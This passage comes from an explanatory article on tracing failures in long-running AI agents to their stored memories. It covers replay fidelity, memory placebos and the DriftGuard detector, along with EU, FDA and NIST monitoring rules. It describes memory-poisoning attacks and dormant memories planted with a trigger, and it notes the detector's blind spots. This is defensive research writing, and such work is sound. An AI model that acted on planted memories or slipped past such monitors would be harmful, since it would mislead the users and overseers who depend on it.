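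*CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one replacement for it turns the failure into a success. When an agent's results vary between runs, this rule can count a step that didn't cause the failure. If rerunning the rest of the task would succeed 30% of the time anyway, trying five irrelevant replacements would yield at least one success 83% of the time. Shah instead compares how often each outcome occurs and reports the uncertainty.

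A repair can also succeed without removing the original cause, as *ReplayRCA* (2026) points out. Adding "take 2% off" to the March 20 prompt would fix that payment, but the note would still be wrong. Changing one component at a time can also miss faults that occur only when two changes are present together, such as the new model and the photographed invoices.

### Checking that the replay is faithful

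The first row of the table, with nothing changed, is easy to skip, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) show why it matters in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random, restored each state five times, and continued with a fixed program in place of a model. The five copies always agreed with each other, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

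The snapshots had left out the position of the random-number generator, so the copies all had the same failures as each other, but not the same ones as the original run. Saving that position removed every difference. Checking only the final scores would not have revealed the problem, because they never differed. Comparing the copies with each other would have missed it too, so a replay has to be checked against the original run.

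A vendor that uses a commercial model usually can't control the provider's random choices or batching, so it can't require a replay to be identical. It can, however, check whether an unchanged replay fails about as often as the live system did. Pakhomov and Nijkamp say researchers should report this measurement before attributing a failure to an agent's history. They found no such measurement reported for any of the replay methods they reviewed.

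### Comparing an aged agent with a fresh one

The same approach can show whether accumulated state is responsible. *ChainSWE*, a benchmark that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, gave coding agents a series of bugs in one project. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from a correct copy of the code, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier work. About half of the later failures came from the inherited code. This damage was in the environment, so clearing the agents' memory would not have helped.

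Comparing an agent that has stored memories with one whose memory is empty changes both the length and the content of what the agent reads. To separate the two, Pakhomov and Nijkamp suggest a placebo, a harmless history of the same length. If the assistant pays Marlow incorrectly when it reads its own notes but correctly when it reads an equal amount of unrelated text, the length of the notes is not the cause. They also suggest changing a text's apparent source while keeping its wording the same. In one experiment they cite, models openly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user or a tool than when it appeared as their own thought. An agent may therefore put too much trust in notes that it recognizes as its own.

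Even with repaired notes, the assistant may copy wrong payments from the ledger. To estimate the full effect of the March 9 rewrite, the vendor would have to restart from before that date and let both the notes and the ledger develop. It can hold the ledger fixed if it only wants to measure the note's effect on one payment. Once the vendor knows that memory is responsible, it can run the write, read and use test to find the stage that failed.

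### DriftGuard

Replaying every decision for every note would be too slow for a working agent, so *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does the replays in advance and trains a model to predict their results. The paper uses "memory drift" to describe when a misleading or planted memory changes what an agent does.

The agent retrieves four memories before each decision. For each memory, a language model writes a neutral version that removes any suspicious instruction but keeps the useful facts. The researchers then continue the task twice, once with the original memory and once with the neutral one. They record whether the next action changed, whether an attack or a rule violation disappeared, and whether a task that had failed now succeeded. They repeat each comparison three times and take the majority result. They then train a model with about 7 billion weights to predict these four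 outcomes from the task so far and the retrieved memories. In use, this model flags risky memories before the agent acts, and another model rewrites them.

The table shows results with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. The score is average precision. A detector that guessed at random would have a score equal to the share of memories that are harmful.

| Test set | Guessing | Claude Opus 5 with examples | DriftGuard |
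|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| AgentPoison | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| MPBench | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

DriftGuard was the best detector, but most of its warnings would still be false because harmful memories are rare. On MPBench, it caught 55% of harmful memories at a setting that flagged 10% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 retrieved memories, that would mean about 23 correct warnings and 96 false ones. False warnings do less harm than they might because DriftGuard rewrites flagged memories instead of deleting them.

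In one test with planted memories that lay dormant until a trigger appeared, DriftGuard cut the attack success rate from 77.4% to 3.3% and raised the share of tasks completed from 11.5% to 56.1%. It added 1.52 seconds per task, while direct replay took about 20 times as long. The detector relied on the history of the task as well as the text, and its score on AgentPoison fell from 0.61 to 0.47 when Pan and colleagues hid that history.

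All of these tests used memories planted for the benchmarks. DriftGuard would probably miss the Marlow fault because "Offers discount" contains no bad instruction to remove. The harm comes from the missing percentage, which a neutral rewrite cannot supply. DriftGuard also changes one memory at a time, so if two notes contain the same false rule, both may be labeled harmless in its training data. To adapt the method to ordinary aging, researchers could replace each note with its earlier text, or with the conversation it came from, and see whether the action changes.

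### What official bodies ask for

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to collect and analyze data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. Providers must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Six months of logs would be enough for the Marlow case but not for a fallback that runs once a year. An invoice assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

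The law passed in 2024 set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems and August 2, 2027 for AI inside products that already need safety approval. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving these dates to no later than December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The consolidated text gives the dates in force.

Providers must also report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The deadline does not limit how long an incident can go undetected, and only the duty to monitor can shorten that delay.

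Under December 2024 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the maker of an AI-enabled medical device can submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes future updates, how the maker will test them and what risks they carry. If the agency authorizes the plan, the maker can release those updates without a new application. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency also encourages makers to plan how they will monitor a device's performance in use. FDA staff advised Zhou and colleagues, who state that their work is not FDA guidance.

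In its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* of 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises organizations to monitor an AI system's behavior in production. It also recommends plans for collecting users' feedback, letting people override the system, responding to incidents and managing changes.

These texts leave the choice of method largely to the provider. None specifically calls for testing an agent that has months of accumulated notes, so a provider could monitor fresh copies every day and never examine the copies its customers use.
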